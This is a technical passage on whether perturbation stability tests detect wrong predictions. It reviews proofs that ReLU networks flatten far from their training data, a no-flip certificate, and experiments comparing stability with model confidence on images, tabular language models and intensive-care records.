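More noise doesn't help much. Even with ten times as much noise (a standard deviation of 3), fewer than one in 9,000 copies of the z = 12 record would fall below the 10% threshold. Measuring the spread in log-odds removes the false reassurance, but the result is then 0.27 for both records, so the test still doesn't distinguish them. A range check on the input would catch the error, because almost nobody is 12 standard deviations above average.

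### Why neural networks go flat

Logistic regression is flat at the extremes because the formula that turns log-odds into a probability levels off. Neural networks usually end with the same formula, but they can transform the inputs in complicated ways first, so it is less obvious that they go flat too. In *Know Your Limits*, Ulmer and Cinà (2021) proved that networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), a common type, also go flat under mild conditions.

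A ReLU returns its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. The network passes the features through layers of weighted sums. It applies a ReLU to every sum except the last, which is the score. The proof tracks the score as one feature grows and the others stay the same.

1. For any given input, each ReLU is either on (passing its input through) or off (returning zero). As long as none of them switches, the whole network is just one weighted sum of the features plus a constant. The ReLUs therefore divide the space of possible inputs into regions, and the score is linear within each region.
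2. There are finitely many regions, because a finite number of ReLUs has a finite number of on-off patterns. Each region is also convex, which means that it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points.
3. As the feature grows, the input moves along a straight line. If it kept changing regions for ever, it would have to return to one that it had left. But convexity means that it could never have left that region in between. So beyond some value it stays in a single region.
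4. In that region the score changes at a constant rate as the feature grows. Unless the rate is zero, the score heads towards plus or minus infinity.
5. The slope of the predicted risk in any feature is p(1 − p) times the slope of the score. The slope of the score is now fixed, while p(1 − p) shrinks exponentially as the score grows. The gradient of the predicted risk therefore tends to zero, and so does the spread for any fixed small noise.

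The result covers risk models with a single output, because the appendix to *Know Your Limits* shows that they are equivalent to a network with one score for each of two classes. If a model has a separate score for each class, those scores also need to grow at different rates, because only the differences between them affect the probabilities. The probability of one class then approaches 1.

A small network shows that a steeper model can be less sensitive to noise. Suppose the log-odds are −3 + 0.9 × max(0, z) + 0.6 × max(0, z − 2). This matches the worked example between 0 and 2, but above 2 the slope rises to 1.5. At z = 12 the log-odds are 13.8, and the spread is about 0.0000005, some 240 times smaller than in the logistic regression. The spread is smaller because the steeper slope pushes the patient further onto the flat part of the curve that converts log-odds to probability.

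Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) had already proved a related result in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. When all of an input's features grow together, the network's confidence approaches 100% in almost every direction. They pointed out that no adjustment to the final probabilities can fix this. Dividing all the scores by a constant, a common way to make a model less confident, only delays the approach to certainty.

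### How far the proof reaches

The proof describes what happens in the limit. It does not specify how extreme a feature's value must be before the prediction flattens, which depends on the network. The theory therefore applies much better to a value multiplied by 1,000, as in the hospital-record experiments of Meijerink and colleagues, than to a slightly unusual blood count.

Another exception occurs near the boundary between two classes, where the risk is close to 0.5 and small changes to the input change it a lot. Ulmer and Cinà trained networks on a simple two-feature dataset and mapped the gradient. They found large flat areas extending away from the data and sensitive strips along the boundaries. If one feature keeps changing in the same direction, the input eventually leaves the strip, unless the strip runs exactly parallel to that feature's axis. In that case the feature has no effect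 on the score, which breaks the assumption in step 4.

The proof doesn't apply to categorical inputs such as diagnosis codes, because they can't grow without limit. Hein and colleagues note a similar restriction for images, whose pixels have a fixed range. Software that rejects impossible laboratory values protects a risk model in the same way, by limiting the range of its inputs.

Many newer networks replace the ReLU with a smooth version called GELU. Ulmer and Cinà left open whether their result extends to it. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) points out that, like the ReLU, GELU approaches a sloped line on one side and a flat line on the other, and its outputs can grow without limit. The last step of the proof needs only a score that grows steadily, so the predictions of GELU networks probably flatten too.

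In other networks, the flattening happens before the final formula. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) studied layer normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network to a standard mean and variance for each input. They proved that one such layer keeps the average output of an infinitely wide network within fixed limits, however extreme the input. They also trained ordinary-sized networks on three simple curves. Networks without the layer continued the trend at the edge of the data in a straight line, while those with it quickly levelled off.

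Ziomek and colleagues present this as a safety feature, and it may well be one for a robot arm, because the output can't grow without limit. But for a perturbation test, it creates another flat region. A mistyped value could then produce a stable and believable predicted risk of 0.3 instead of 0.9996.

A model's output can be flat even where its confidence is low. Hein and colleagues contrast ReLU networks with radial basis function networks, whose scores are sums of bumps centred on the training cases. Far from all the training cases, the bumps fade to zero and the network gives each class about the same probability. The low confidence would alert a user that something was wrong, but a perturbation test would miss the problem because the output is as flat at 0.5 as it is at 1.

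Developers can reduce the overconfidence by changing the network. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class that gets most of the probability far from the training data, and *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020) allows for uncertainty in the network's weights. A hospital that has bought a finished model usually can't make either change.

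Ulmer and Cinà extended their proof to groups of networks, such as several networks trained separately on the same data. Each network settles into its own final region, so the disagreement between them also stops changing, though it can stop at a high value. If half of the networks settle at a risk of 0 and half at 1, their disagreement is obvious, even though a perturbation test on any one of them would show no instability.

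### Decision trees

A decision tree applies a series of tests, such as whether z is above 2.5, and returns the risk stored at the end of the branch. If 2.5 is the highest split on z anywhere in the tree, a record with z = 12 gets the same prediction as an otherwise identical record with z = 3. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 would have to fall more than 30 standard deviations below its mean to change the prediction at z = 12, so in practice the spread of predictions is exactly zero. Random forests average many trees and boosted trees add them, so their predictions are also constant above the highest split on z in any of their trees.

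The stored risk comes from the training patients on that branch, so it could be moderate. Here too, the mistyped record can have a believable risk and no spread.

Trees are also flat between splits, even for ordinary patients. Their slope is zero almost everywhere, so the small-noise formula would give everyone a spread of zero. The tester has to make actual noisy copies to find the patients close to a split. For these patients, the spread depends on where the algorithm happened to place the split, and a patient slightly further away may have no spread at all.

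### Unfamiliar inputs closer to the data

The proofs concern extreme inputs, but predictions for unfamiliar inputs can be steadier than those for familiar ones even when the inputs are not extreme. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, compared images that a network had learned to classify with images from other collections. When the network was equally confident about a familiar and an unfamiliar image, the gradient tended to be larger for the familiar one.

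One detector of unfamiliar images changes every pixel very slightly in whichever direction raises the network's confidence. This tends to raise confidence more for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones, which makes the two groups easier to separate. The detector then accepts an image as familiar if the new confidence is above a cut-off. In one comparison, with the cut-off set to accept 95% of familiar images, the pixel change and a rescaling of the scores together cut the share of unfamiliar images that passed as familiar from 34.7% to 4.3%.

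Because these changes were deliberate, the result doesn't carry over directly to a test with random noise. But it does undermine such a test's assumption that more movement means a less trustworthy prediction. In Liang and colleagues' images, more movement at the same confidence was a sign that the image resembled the network's training data.

### What a flip requires

The results so far depend on the type of model. Kalita and Singh proved a simple inequality about flips that applies to any classifier that gives each class a score and picks the highest. The margin is the gap between the two highest scores for the original input. The displacement is the list of changes in all the scores when noise is added, and its length is the square root of the sum of their squares. Noise can flip the predicted class only if:

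margin ≤ √2 × length of the displacement

To prove it, let A be the original top class, B the class that overtakes it, and Δ_A and Δ_B the changes in their scores.

1. A originally leads B by at least the margin, since B is at best the runner-up.
2. For B to catch up, its score has to gain at least that much on A's, so Δ_B − Δ_A ≥ margin.
3. The gain can't be more than |Δ_A| + |Δ_B|.
4. For any two numbers u and v, (u + v)² ≤ 2(u² + v²), because the difference between the two sides is (u − v)². So |Δ_A| + |Δ_B| ≤ √2 × √(Δ_A² + Δ_B²).
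5. The changes in the other classes' scores can only make the displacement longer, which gives the result.

For example, if three classes have scores of 2.0, 1.2 and −0.5, the margin is 0.8, and no displacement shorter than 0.57 can change the answer. No larger limit would hold, because lowering the top score by 0.4 and raising the second by 0.4 is a displacement of exactly that length and produces a tie.

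In the simpler case of a risk model with one score and a fixed threshold, the margin is the distance from the threshold in log-odds. A prediction flips only if its log-odds move at least that far toward the threshold. For the patient with z = 1, the margin is 0.097.

### When stability adds something to confidence

The inequality separates a flip into two ingredients. The margin is already available from the original prediction, so any new information has to come from the displacement. Kalita and Singh turned this into a precise condition. Suppose that, among inputs with the same original scores, the displacement is unrelated to whether the prediction is correct. Then:

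P(correct | scores and stability) = P(correct | scores)

Flip rates and changes in confidence are calculated only from the original scores and the displacements. If the displacements add no information about correctness once the scores are known, these measures add none either, so no combination of stability and scores can have a higher AUROC for finding errors than the best use of the scores alone.

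The qualifier "the best use" matters because a model's raw confidence may be a poor summary of its scores. A stability measure could then outperform raw confidence without containing any new information.

Logistic regression with the same noise distribution for everyone always meets the condition, because the displacement in log-odds is a random draw unrelated to the patient. Noise that differs between patients can violate the condition in a useful way. If bedside devices give less precise values than the laboratory, and predictions based on those values are wrong more often, then patients with larger displacements do have less reliable predictions.

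The condition can also fail in the opposite direction. Liang and colleagues found that predictions change less for unfamiliar inputs than for familiar ones with the same scores. If the model is also wrong more often about the unfamiliar inputs, then stability is still informative, but greater stability indicates a higher chance of error. A tester who flags the least stable cases would miss the ones most likely to be wrong.

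Kalita and Singh expected the condition to fail when corrupted input inflates the model's confidence. Their experiments supported this, and the condition nearly held on clean images. A hospital can check the condition for a risk model once outcomes are known. It would group patients by predicted risk and compare, within each group, how often the outcome occurred among patients with high and low spreads. If the rates don't differ, the spread adds no information about the outcome beyond the predicted risk.

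### A no-flip certificate

Kalita and Singh also used the inequality to identify predictions that noise is unlikely to flip, without running the noise test on each new case. The method needs past cases but not their outcomes. *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis* (Blanchet, Cui and colleagues, 2024) defines a model's stability as the smallest change to a dataset that would raise the model's average loss to a chosen level. Unlike Kalita and Singh's method, calculating this measure requires known outcomes.

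The procedure has four steps:

1. For each of n past cases, make the noisy copies and record √2 times the length of the largest displacement.
2. Choose an acceptable error rate β, such as 0.05.
3. Sort the n results and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − β), rounded up, just as for a cut-off on the spread. Call it q.
4. Certify a new case if its margin is greater than q.

If a new case comes from the same population as the past ones, the chance that it is certified and then flips under the same kind of noise is at most β. By the inequality, a certified case can flip only if √2 times its largest displacement is at least its margin, which is greater than q. The new case's displacement is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so the probability that √2 times it exceeds q is at most β.

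Kalita and Singh tested the certificate in 84 runs with image classifiers, using 1,000 calibration images in each run. The guarantee held every time.

| β | Images certified | Certified and flipped | Highest in any run | Accuracy if certified | Accuracy if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 12.6% | under 0.01% | 0.1% | 97.7% | 84.1% |
| 0.05 | 23.2% | 0.02% | 0.3% | 98.9% | 82.6% |
| 0.10 | 29.5% | 0.05% | 0.5% | 99.2% | 81.4% |

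Flips were far rarer than the guarantee allows, because the inequality assumes that every displacement points in the worst possible direction. This caution also leaves most images uncertified. At β = 0.05, the share certified ranged from 1.2% for convolutional networks on a set of very small photographs to 63.5% for transformers, a newer type of network, on larger photographs.

The share of past displacements large enough to overcome a case's margin also gives an upper limit on that case's chance of flipping. With a correction for the limited number of past cases, this limit was not too low in any of the 5,040 groups of predictions that Kalita and Singh checked. It was loose, however, averaging 27% in the runs with convolutional networks, where only about 5% of predictions flipped.

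### What the certificate leaves open

The guarantee limits the chance that a case is both certified and flips, not the chance that a certified case flips. If 23.2% of cases are certified and β is 0.05, more than a fifth of the certified cases could flip without violating the guarantee. If only 1.2% are certified, all of them could. The low flip rates in the table are experimental results, and they are much lower than the proof guarantees.

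The certificate also depends on new cases coming from the same population as the past ones. After a change in population or equipment, the displacements may be larger, and q may be too low. Kalita and Singh tested this with corrupted photographs, keeping the q they had calculated from clean ones. They certified between 0.02% and 0.8% of the corrupted images, compared with 0.1% to 3.3% of the clean images in the same runs, and none of the certified corrupted images flipped. This is reassuring about those corruptions, which left very few images with a large enough margin, but it is weak evidence about a change that increases the margins.

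A mistyped value can do that. In the worked example, with one noisy copy per patient, 95% of displacements in log-odds are below 0.53. The patient with z = 1 has a margin of 0.097 from the 10% threshold, so the prediction is not certified. If the same patient is recorded as z = 12, the margin is 10 and the prediction is easily certified. The certificate is correct, because noise of this size won't flip the prediction. The same happens with a ReLU network far from its training data, where the margin keeps growing while the displacement stays the same size.

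## Experiments comparing stability with the model's own confidence

A perturbation test requires K extra predictions, so it is worth running only if it finds errors that can't be detected from the original prediction, which already includes the model's confidence. When the redundancy condition holds, stability adds no information beyond that confidence. Experiments can show how closely real models meet this condition.

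### How Kalita and Singh ran the comparison

Kalita and Singh ran 201 evaluations of image classifiers, each on 1,000 images. The images came from four collections: two of animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10 and STL-10), one of outdoor scenes and one of retinal scans. The six changes were mild: a two-degree rotation, slightly more brightness, slightly more contrast, faint random noise, a slight blur and JPEG compression.

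For each image, they combined the label stability (one minus the flip rate) with the average change in confidence:

combined score = ½ × label stability + ½ × (1 − average change in confidence)

If one copy in six flips and confidence changes by 0.06 on average, the combined score is 0.89.

A prediction counted as an error if the predicted class was wrong. The AUROC here measures how well a score ranks correct predictions above wrong ones. The main baseline was confidence, which is the probability the model gave its top class for the unaltered image.

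### Results on clean images

Confidence found errors better than stability did in all five groups of models. The table shows the average AUROC for each.

| Models | Evaluations | Confidence | Combined score | Label stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks with a new last layer | 48 | 0.876 | 0.819 | 0.700 |
| Transformers with a new last layer | 36 | 0.891 | 0.855 | 0.707 |
| Networks trained entirely on CIFAR-10 | 42 | 0.920 | 0.904 | 0.781 |
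| A varied set of 13 networks | 39 | 0.865 | 0.778 | 0.704 |
| Sets of five last layers on one network | 36 | 0.851 | 0.786 | 0.678 |

The networks in the first row are "frozen". They had already been trained on a large general collection of photographs, and Kalita and Singh trained only a new last layer for each task. For these networks, the combined score trailed confidence by 0.057 (95% interval 0.043 to 0.073) and was behind in all 16 pairings of a network with an image collection. The gap was smaller for networks trained entirely on CIFAR-10, but the combined score still beat confidence in only 3 of those 42 evaluations.

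Users most need help with confident errors, since they are already likely to check an unconfident prediction. Kalita and Singh looked separately at predictions with a confidence of at least 0.90. There were about 600 of these in each evaluation, including 15 errors. Label stability was close to chance, with an AUROC of 0.508. The combined score reached 0.692, but the margin, which needs no copies, reached 0.773. Label stability probably did badly because few of these predictions flipped, so most of them had the same perfect score and could not be ranked against each other.

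A weak score can still be useful if it catches different errors from a strong one. To check this, Kalita and Singh fitted a model that predicted errors from confidence and the margin. Adding label stability raised its AUROC by 0.001, but adding the change in confidence as well left the AUROC 0.001 lower than with neither addition. Three other ways of measuring the change in confidence didn't close the gap, nor did different weights for the two halves of the combined score.

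They also tested the redundancy condition more directly. They sorted the images in each evaluation into ten groups by margin and checked whether, within each group, the noise moved the scores further for wrong predictions than for correct ones. The size of the displacement was barely better than chance at finding errors, with an AUROC of 0.515, and label stability reached 0.535. So the images that flipped were mostly those with small margins, which could already be identified from the original prediction.

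### Why averaging works better than measuring disagreement

The copies were more useful when Kalita and Singh averaged the networks' predictions over them. For the networks trained entirely on CIFAR-10, they made a separate set of copies by mirroring each image and shifting it by two pixels. The average confidence over these copies detected errors with an AUROC of 0.939, compared with 0.920 for confidence on the original images. This contradicted their prediction that no score based on altered copies would beat confidence on the originals.

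That comparison used different alterations from the combined score, so it doesn't isolate the effect of averaging. The varied set of 13 networks gives a fairer test, because average confidence and agreement on the class were both computed from the same copies. Average confidence had an AUROC of 0.865, the same as the original confidence, while the share of copies that agreed on the class had an AUROC of 0.742.

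Averaging a model's predictions across altered versions of an image preserves their level, which a measure of disagreement discards. Suppose a model gives one image a probability of 0.95 and another 0.55, and neither prediction changes when the tester alters the image. Disagreement is zero for both, even though the second prediction is close to a coin toss. Averaging also reduces the effect of chance quirks in how the model handled the original image, much as averaging two blood tests reduces measurement error.

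Kalita and Singh saw an extreme case when they stopped training a network's last layer after only 50 steps. Its predictions were right 79% of the time, but its average confidence was 0.26. Its confidence hardly changed between copies because it was low for all of them, so the average combined score was about 0.94, almost the same as for a fully trained version. Measuring stability therefore didn't reveal the underconfidence, which was clear from comparing confidence with accuracy.

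This suggests that someone testing a risk model should report the copies' average risk as well as their spread. But the average isn't necessarily better than the original risk. In logistic regression with the same noise for everyone, the two rank patients in the same order.

### Noisy images

Stability was more useful when damage to the image had inflated the model's confidence. Kalita and Singh tested the 14 CIFAR-10 networks on a standard set of damaged images, with 19 types of damage at five levels of severity. Across all of them, the combined score was still slightly worse than confidence, at 0.828 against 0.835. The combined score beat the margin by 0.05 to 0.11 on the four types of random noise, but was about 0.04 worse on blurred images.

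Adding stability to confidence helped more on types of damage where the networks were more overconfident. Across the 19 types, the rank correlation between the benefit and overconfidence was 0.88. On noisy images, the networks' average confidence was 38 percentage points higher than their accuracy.

Blurring was the most useful single change for detecting errors on noisy images. A score based on blurring alone had an AUROC of 0.878, compared with 0.753 for the margin. Unlike adding noise, blurring removes some of the noise already in the image, so if the prediction changes afterwards, the noise probably caused the original prediction. The closest equivalent for a patient record might be to replace a suspicious laboratory value with one estimated from the patient's earlier results, then see how much the predicted risk changes.

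To use stability in practice, a detector needs a weight for it. Kalita and Singh used images with known labels to train detectors that combined stability with confidence, and compared them with detectors that used confidence alone.

| Images used to train the detector | Gain in AUROC on noisy images from adding stability |
|---|---|
| The same type of noise | +0.13 |
| All other types of damage, including other noise | +0.067 |
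| Other damage only, with no noise | +0.002 |
| Clean images only | +0.009 |

The gain nearly vanished unless the training images included noise. Adding stability made the detector worse on blurred images, by 0.046, when its training images included no blurring. The fixed combined score needs no training, but a user would have to know that an image was noisy before choosing it over the model's confidence. A hospital would face the same difficulty with a new kind of recording error, because it would need past examples with known outcomes to learn what instability indicated about its predictions.

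Stronger changes didn't help either. When Kalita and Singh increased the strength of all six changes in steps, the combined score's AUROC on clean images fell from 0.903 at the mildest setting to 0.755 at the strongest. Strong noise also flips correct predictions, so increasing the noise is a poor response to seeing few flips.

Deliberate attacks can also inflate a model's confidence. Stability detects the altered images better than confidence does, but an attacker who knows about the test can design images that pass it.

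### What carries over to risk models

All of these results come from image classifiers, so the AUROC figures don't apply to a sepsis score or a credit score, but the explanation for them does. If noise moves right and wrong predictions by similar amounts, the flip rate mostly duplicates the information in the margin.

A risk prediction can also flip without being wrong. A photograph of a cat still shows a cat after a two-degree rotation, so if the predicted class changes, at least one of the two predictions is wrong. But a patient whose creatinine is slightly higher may really have a slightly higher risk, so the model can be right both times, even if the two risks fall on opposite sides of a treatment threshold.

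For rare outcomes, confidence is also a harder baseline for stability to beat. Suppose a model predicts death in hospital and gives every patient a risk below 0.5. It then classifies every patient as a survivor, so its errors are the patients who die, and its least confident predictions are those with the highest risks. The AUROC of confidence for finding errors therefore equals the model's ordinary AUROC for predicting death. To do better, the spread of predictions under noise would have to rank patients by their risk of death more accurately than the predicted risk does. This is possible if the model fails to capture something important, but difficult for a test that uses only the same model and inputs.

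### Language models that classify table rows

Several recent studies have tested stability on tabular records using language models, which read each record as text. In *Typed Decision Models on Tabular Data*, Zhang, Ye and Zha (2026) studied models that return a probability for each of a fixed set of answers. They rewrote each record without changing its content, for example by reordering the columns or turning the values into sentences. These changes differ from numerical noise, but they can also be used to test whether instability reveals more than the model's confidence does.

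On 3,481 rows from ten datasets, between 32% and 40% of each decision model's classifications changed under at least one of six rewrites. The model's confidence in its original answer predicted which classifications would change, with an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.87. Among the most confident quarter of rows, no more than about 3% changed.

Confidence was much worse at finding wrong answers, and stability was also poor at this. For Jev, one of the four decision models, 23% of all classifications were wrong but stayed the same under every rewrite. These stable wrong classifications made up more than half of Jev's errors, and their average confidence was 0.78, almost the same as the 0.79 for classifications that were stable and right.

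The published shares make it possible to compare the two methods at finding errors. If a test simply flags some cases and not others, its AUROC is:

½ × (1 + share of errors flagged − share of correct predictions flagged)

Flagging every row that changed under any rewrite would catch 44% of Jev's errors but also flag 27% of its correct classifications, which gives an AUROC of about 0.59. The middle column below shows the AUROC for the other models, calculated the same way.

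| Model | Changed under any rewrite | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Clef | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Kev-27B | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | 0.67 | 0.74 |

Measuring stability with six extra requests per row did no better than using the confidence that came with the first answer. Counting the rewrites that changed the answer, instead of only checking whether any did, might somewhat improve the figures in the middle column.

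Zhang and colleagues also used the rewrites to improve predictions. They asked the models again, in four other formats, about the quarter of rows where the models were least confident, and combined the answers. For three of the decision models, this achieved most of the improvement that came from asking again about every row. The improvement came mostly from avoiding the original format, which was the weakest for nearly all the models. Even so, a tester with limited computing time could use confidence to decide which cases to perturb.

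### Results that favour stability

Hamman, Dissanayake and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Prediction Consistency Under Fine-Tuning Multiplicity in Tabular LLMs*, obtained better results for stability. They trained the same language model 40 times on a small set of records, changing only the random seed. The resulting models were about equally accurate, but with 128 training records they assigned conflicting classes to between 9% and 17% of cases, depending on the dataset. The datasets covered heart disease, diabetes, German credit, bank marketing, incomes and cars.

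Hamman and colleagues wanted to predict this disagreement using only one of the models. They added noise to its embedding, the list of numbers into which a language model converts the text of a record, and made 30 copies of each case. Their stability score was:

stability = copies' average probability − average absolute change from the original probability

Both probabilities are for the predicted class. The score is high only if the model gives that class a high probability on the copies and the probability varies little between them.

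The stability score tracked disagreement between the 40 models more closely than the original probability did in 20 of 24 comparisons. The two measures tied in two comparisons, and the original probability did better in the other two. The benefit varied a lot. For heart disease, the rank correlation with disagreement between pairs of models was 0.90 for stability and 0.46 for the original probability. For diabetes, the figures were 0.95 and 0.93, and for German credit, the original probability did slightly better.

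These models may suit the test unusually well. When Hamman and colleagues trained them on simple artificial data with two features, small patches of one class appeared inside areas where the model otherwise confidently predicted the other. Logistic regression doesn't produce such patches, and in these models their locations changed with the random seed. The model could be confident about a case inside a patch, but noise would move some copies of the case outside it, where the prediction is different, and so show that the original prediction was unstable.

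The size of the noise also mattered. When it was very small, the copies were almost identical and stability was no more informative than the original probability, and when it was too large, the copies had little in common with the original case. Hamman and colleagues also measured only the variation between copies, without their average probability, and the correlations were consistently weaker. This agrees with Kalita and Singh's finding that the average matters more than the disagreement.

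All 40 models can agree and still be wrong, so Hamman and colleagues also compared stability with correctness, using about 100,000 hospital readmission records. Stability averaged 0.87 for correct predictions and 0.57 for wrong ones, a gap of about two standard deviations. The original probability averaged 0.90 for correct predictions and 0.80 for wrong ones, a gap of about half a standard deviation. This would be a large advantage for the perturbation test.

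Another result from Hamman and colleagues casts doubt on the comparison. If the original probability is p₀, a copy with probability p contributes p − |p₀ − p| to the stability score. This equals p₀ if p is at least p₀ and is less than p₀ otherwise, so the stability score can't exceed the original probability. Yet they report that 22% of the readmission predictions had a probability below 0.75 and a stability score of at least 0.75, which is impossible if both refer to the same class.

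One possible explanation is that stability used the predicted class, while the original probability was always for one fixed class, such as readmission. A confident prediction that a patient would not be readmitted would then have counted as unconfident, making confidence look worse than it is. The comparisons on the other datasets could have the same problem.

The stability test was much faster than retraining. On the incomes dataset, training 100 models took 456 minutes and running them took another 95, while calculating stability for one model took 19 minutes. Getting the ordinary probabilities took half a minute.

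### Other tests on tabular data

Detavernier and De Bock (2026), in *Robustness Quantification and Uncertainty Quantification*, tested a different kind of stability on 14 tabular datasets, including German credit and heart disease. They measured how far the model's learned probabilities, rather than its inputs, could change before its predicted class changed. They found that this could identify errors better than standard measures of uncertainty, including confidence, and that combining the two approaches could work better still.

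Their models learn how common each kind of record is, as well as which class it belongs to. One of their measures is Δ / (1 + Δ), where:

Δ = probability of this record × gap between the probabilities of the top two classes

Suppose two loan applicants both have class probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. If one applicant's record has a probability of 0.001 and the other's 0.00001, Δ is 100 times larger for the first, although confidence is the same for both. Δ can therefore be used to detect rare records, and it takes only one prediction. Most risk models can't produce it, because they learn the risk for a given record but not how common the record is.

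Other work on tabular models has used altered copies without settling whether they add information beyond the model's own confidence. *Improving Deep Tabular Learning* (2025) suggests hiding random features in each copy and using the standard deviation of the predictions as a measure of uncertainty. The network also trains on records with hidden features, so the copies resemble its training data, which avoids one of the problems with impossible copies.

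*GOTabPFN* (2026) describes a test on 62 samples. Voting across five copies of each sample, with noise or missing features, gave the same accuracy as the original predictions, 98.4%, and the predicted class changed in any copy for only two samples. Since the model made only one error originally, at least one of those two unstable predictions was right. One error is too few to show whether instability is a useful warning.

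None of these studies adds realistic measurement error to the numbers in patients' records and then checks whether the spread of the resulting predictions can be used to detect wrong predictions that the model's confidence doesn't flag. The evidence for the perturbation test on tabular data is therefore indirect.

### When too little change is the warning

Khomiakov and Frellsen interpreted stability in the opposite way. They tested a language model as a "judge", which labels or evaluates data in place of a person. A judge that uses the information in a record should become less accurate as noise destroys that information, so they treated a judge that was unaffected by heavy noise as suspect.

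The judge, GPT-5 mini, saw 20 labelled examples and at most ten numerical features per record. The weakest noise, at 40 decibels, had a standard deviation 1% of the feature's. Khomiakov and Frellsen measured accuracy five times at each noise level and fitted a straight line. They called a dataset sensitive if the line sloped downwards more than chance would explain.

Only 49 of 138 classification datasets, and 5 of 21 datasets where the model had to predict a number, were sensitive to added noise. Accuracy fell by about 5 percentage points for every 10 decibels of extra noise on a heart-disease dataset, but didn't fall at all on a dataset of Polish company bankruptcies. Accuracy fell on all four text datasets when words were dropped or misspelled.

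Khomiakov and Frellsen suggest that the judge may have relied on shortcuts or on datasets it had memorised. Some of the results could have less worrying explanations. If bankruptcies were rare, a judge that predicted survival for every company would be right most of the time, and noise couldn't change its accuracy. The noise also didn't alter categories, so the judge could still use them. Some features may have contained more information than the task needed.

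To find out whether insensitivity was a sign of poor performance, they compared the judge's accuracy on clean data from 124 of the smaller datasets. Median accuracy was 0.69 for sensitive datasets and 0.62 for insensitive ones. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.04 to 0.19, so there may be no real difference. Even a real difference could arise simply because noise can't make the judge much worse if it is already close to guessing on clean data.

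This test measures accuracy, so it requires known outcomes. It evaluates a whole dataset, not an individual patient's prediction. A hospital still waiting for outcomes could run a simpler version by adding heavy noise to one feature at a time and checking whether the predicted risks change at all. If large changes to blood pressure never affect a heart-risk model's predictions, the model isn't using blood pressure.

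## Experiments with wrong values and rare cases

Meijerink and colleagues ran the clearest experiments with wrong values. They used 21,139 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-III, a public database from a Boston hospital, to train and test models that predict death in hospital from the first 48 hours of data. The patient died in 13.23% of the stays. The models used 714 features, such as a clinical variable's minimum, mean or number of measurements over part of the stay. To imitate corrupted records, the researchers multiplied one feature at a time by a fixed factor across the whole test set, and averaged the results for 30 randomly chosen features.

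The researchers compared four measures of uncertainty. Three came from groups of risk predictions made by five neural networks trained separately, by one network run 100 times with random parts switched off, and by five logistic regressions fitted to different resamples of the data. For each group, they averaged the predictions and treated an average near 0.5 as uncertain. The fourth measure came from a novelty detector called a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses a record into a summary and then tries to rebuild the record. It learns to rebuild records like those in its training data, so a large rebuilding error suggests an unfamiliar input.

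The autoencoder's error rose for the corrupted records. The other three measures did not rise, and the ensembles became more certain on average. Meijerink and colleagues explain this with the example of a patient whose recorded temperature is 100 °C. A model that has learned that risk rises with temperature will reasonably extrapolate to a very high risk, even though the record is certainly wrong.

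*Trust Issues* (Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà, 2020) extended the experiment to factors of 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000, and to a second database, eICU, with 38,072 stays from hospitals across the United States. It used the AUROC to measure how well uncertainty ranked corrupted records above uncorrupted ones. The AUROC should have risen as the values became more extreme, but for most of the models it fell to far below 0.5, so anyone who used the uncertainty to decide which predictions to trust would have trusted those for the corrupted records more.

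The autoencoder was again an exception, as was a simpler linear method of the same kind. Two unusual kinds of neural network also did fairly well. One, Bayes by Backprop, predicted death poorly, with an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.63, compared with about 0.85 for an ordinary network. The other was an ensemble whose training pulls each network towards a different random point, which makes the networks disagree more. It predicted death almost as well as an ordinary network. But neither method was dependable, because both could identify eICU patients as unfamiliar after training on MIMIC-III, but not MIMIC-III patients after training on eICU.

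### From ensembles to added noise

Both studies tested ensembles and similar scores, and neither added random noise to the inputs. Their results are relevant to noise tests because *Know Your Limits* describes regions far from the training data where a model's output barely changes with its inputs. A model that is wrongly certain in such a region will usually also look misleadingly stable when noise is added.

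For logistic regression, if everyone's inputs get the same noise, the spread of predictions ranks records in the same order as the uncertainty scores that Ulmer and colleagues calculated, so the spread would have had the same AUROC. Logistic regression was among the models that failed, so a perturbation test on it would have failed equally badly.

For neural networks, the failure of the perturbation test has been predicted but not measured. A moderate error in a value could move a record to a region where the log-odds are steep enough for the spread to serve as a warning, but a sufficiently extreme error could not.

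### Repetitions with newer models

The 2020 studies used small networks that few developers would choose today. In *Unmasking the Chameleons*, Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná (2023) repeated the test with eICU and MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the Boston database. They compared 24 ways of detecting unfamiliar records and applied many of them to three kinds of network, including a transformer designed for tabular data. The table shows the AUROC for detecting corrupted eICU records, averaged over 100 choices of feature.

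| Detection method | Value × 10 | Value × 100 | Value × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence of a simple network | 0.405 | 0.271 | 0.142 |
| The same, after a small deliberate change to the input | 0.405 | 0.270 | 0.140 |
| Confidence of a residual network | 0.494 | 0.351 | 0.168 |
| Confidence of a transformer | 0.509 | 0.558 | 0.713 |
| Autoencoder | 0.805 | 0.884 | 0.900 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.844 | 0.894 | 0.905 |

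The local outlier factor is another novelty detector. It compares how crowded the training data is around a record with how crowded it is around the record's nearest neighbours.

The experiment in the second row is the closest of these to a perturbation test. It uses Liang and colleagues' detector, which changes each input slightly to raise the model's confidence. The detector worked well on images, but here the change to the input made no practical difference. Unlike a perturbation test, the detector uses a deliberate change instead of random noise and doesn't measure the spread of the outputs. But both methods depend on the output responding to small changes in the input, and in a flat region it barely responds.

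The transformer improved as the errors grew, as it should, but at a factor of 10 it was no better than guessing. A misplaced decimal point produces an error of this size, so this is probably the most realistic of the three factors. When Azizmalayeri and colleagues trained the transformer on a simple dataset with two features, its confidence fell in some directions away from the data but rose in others, so high confidence did not always mean that an input was close to the data.

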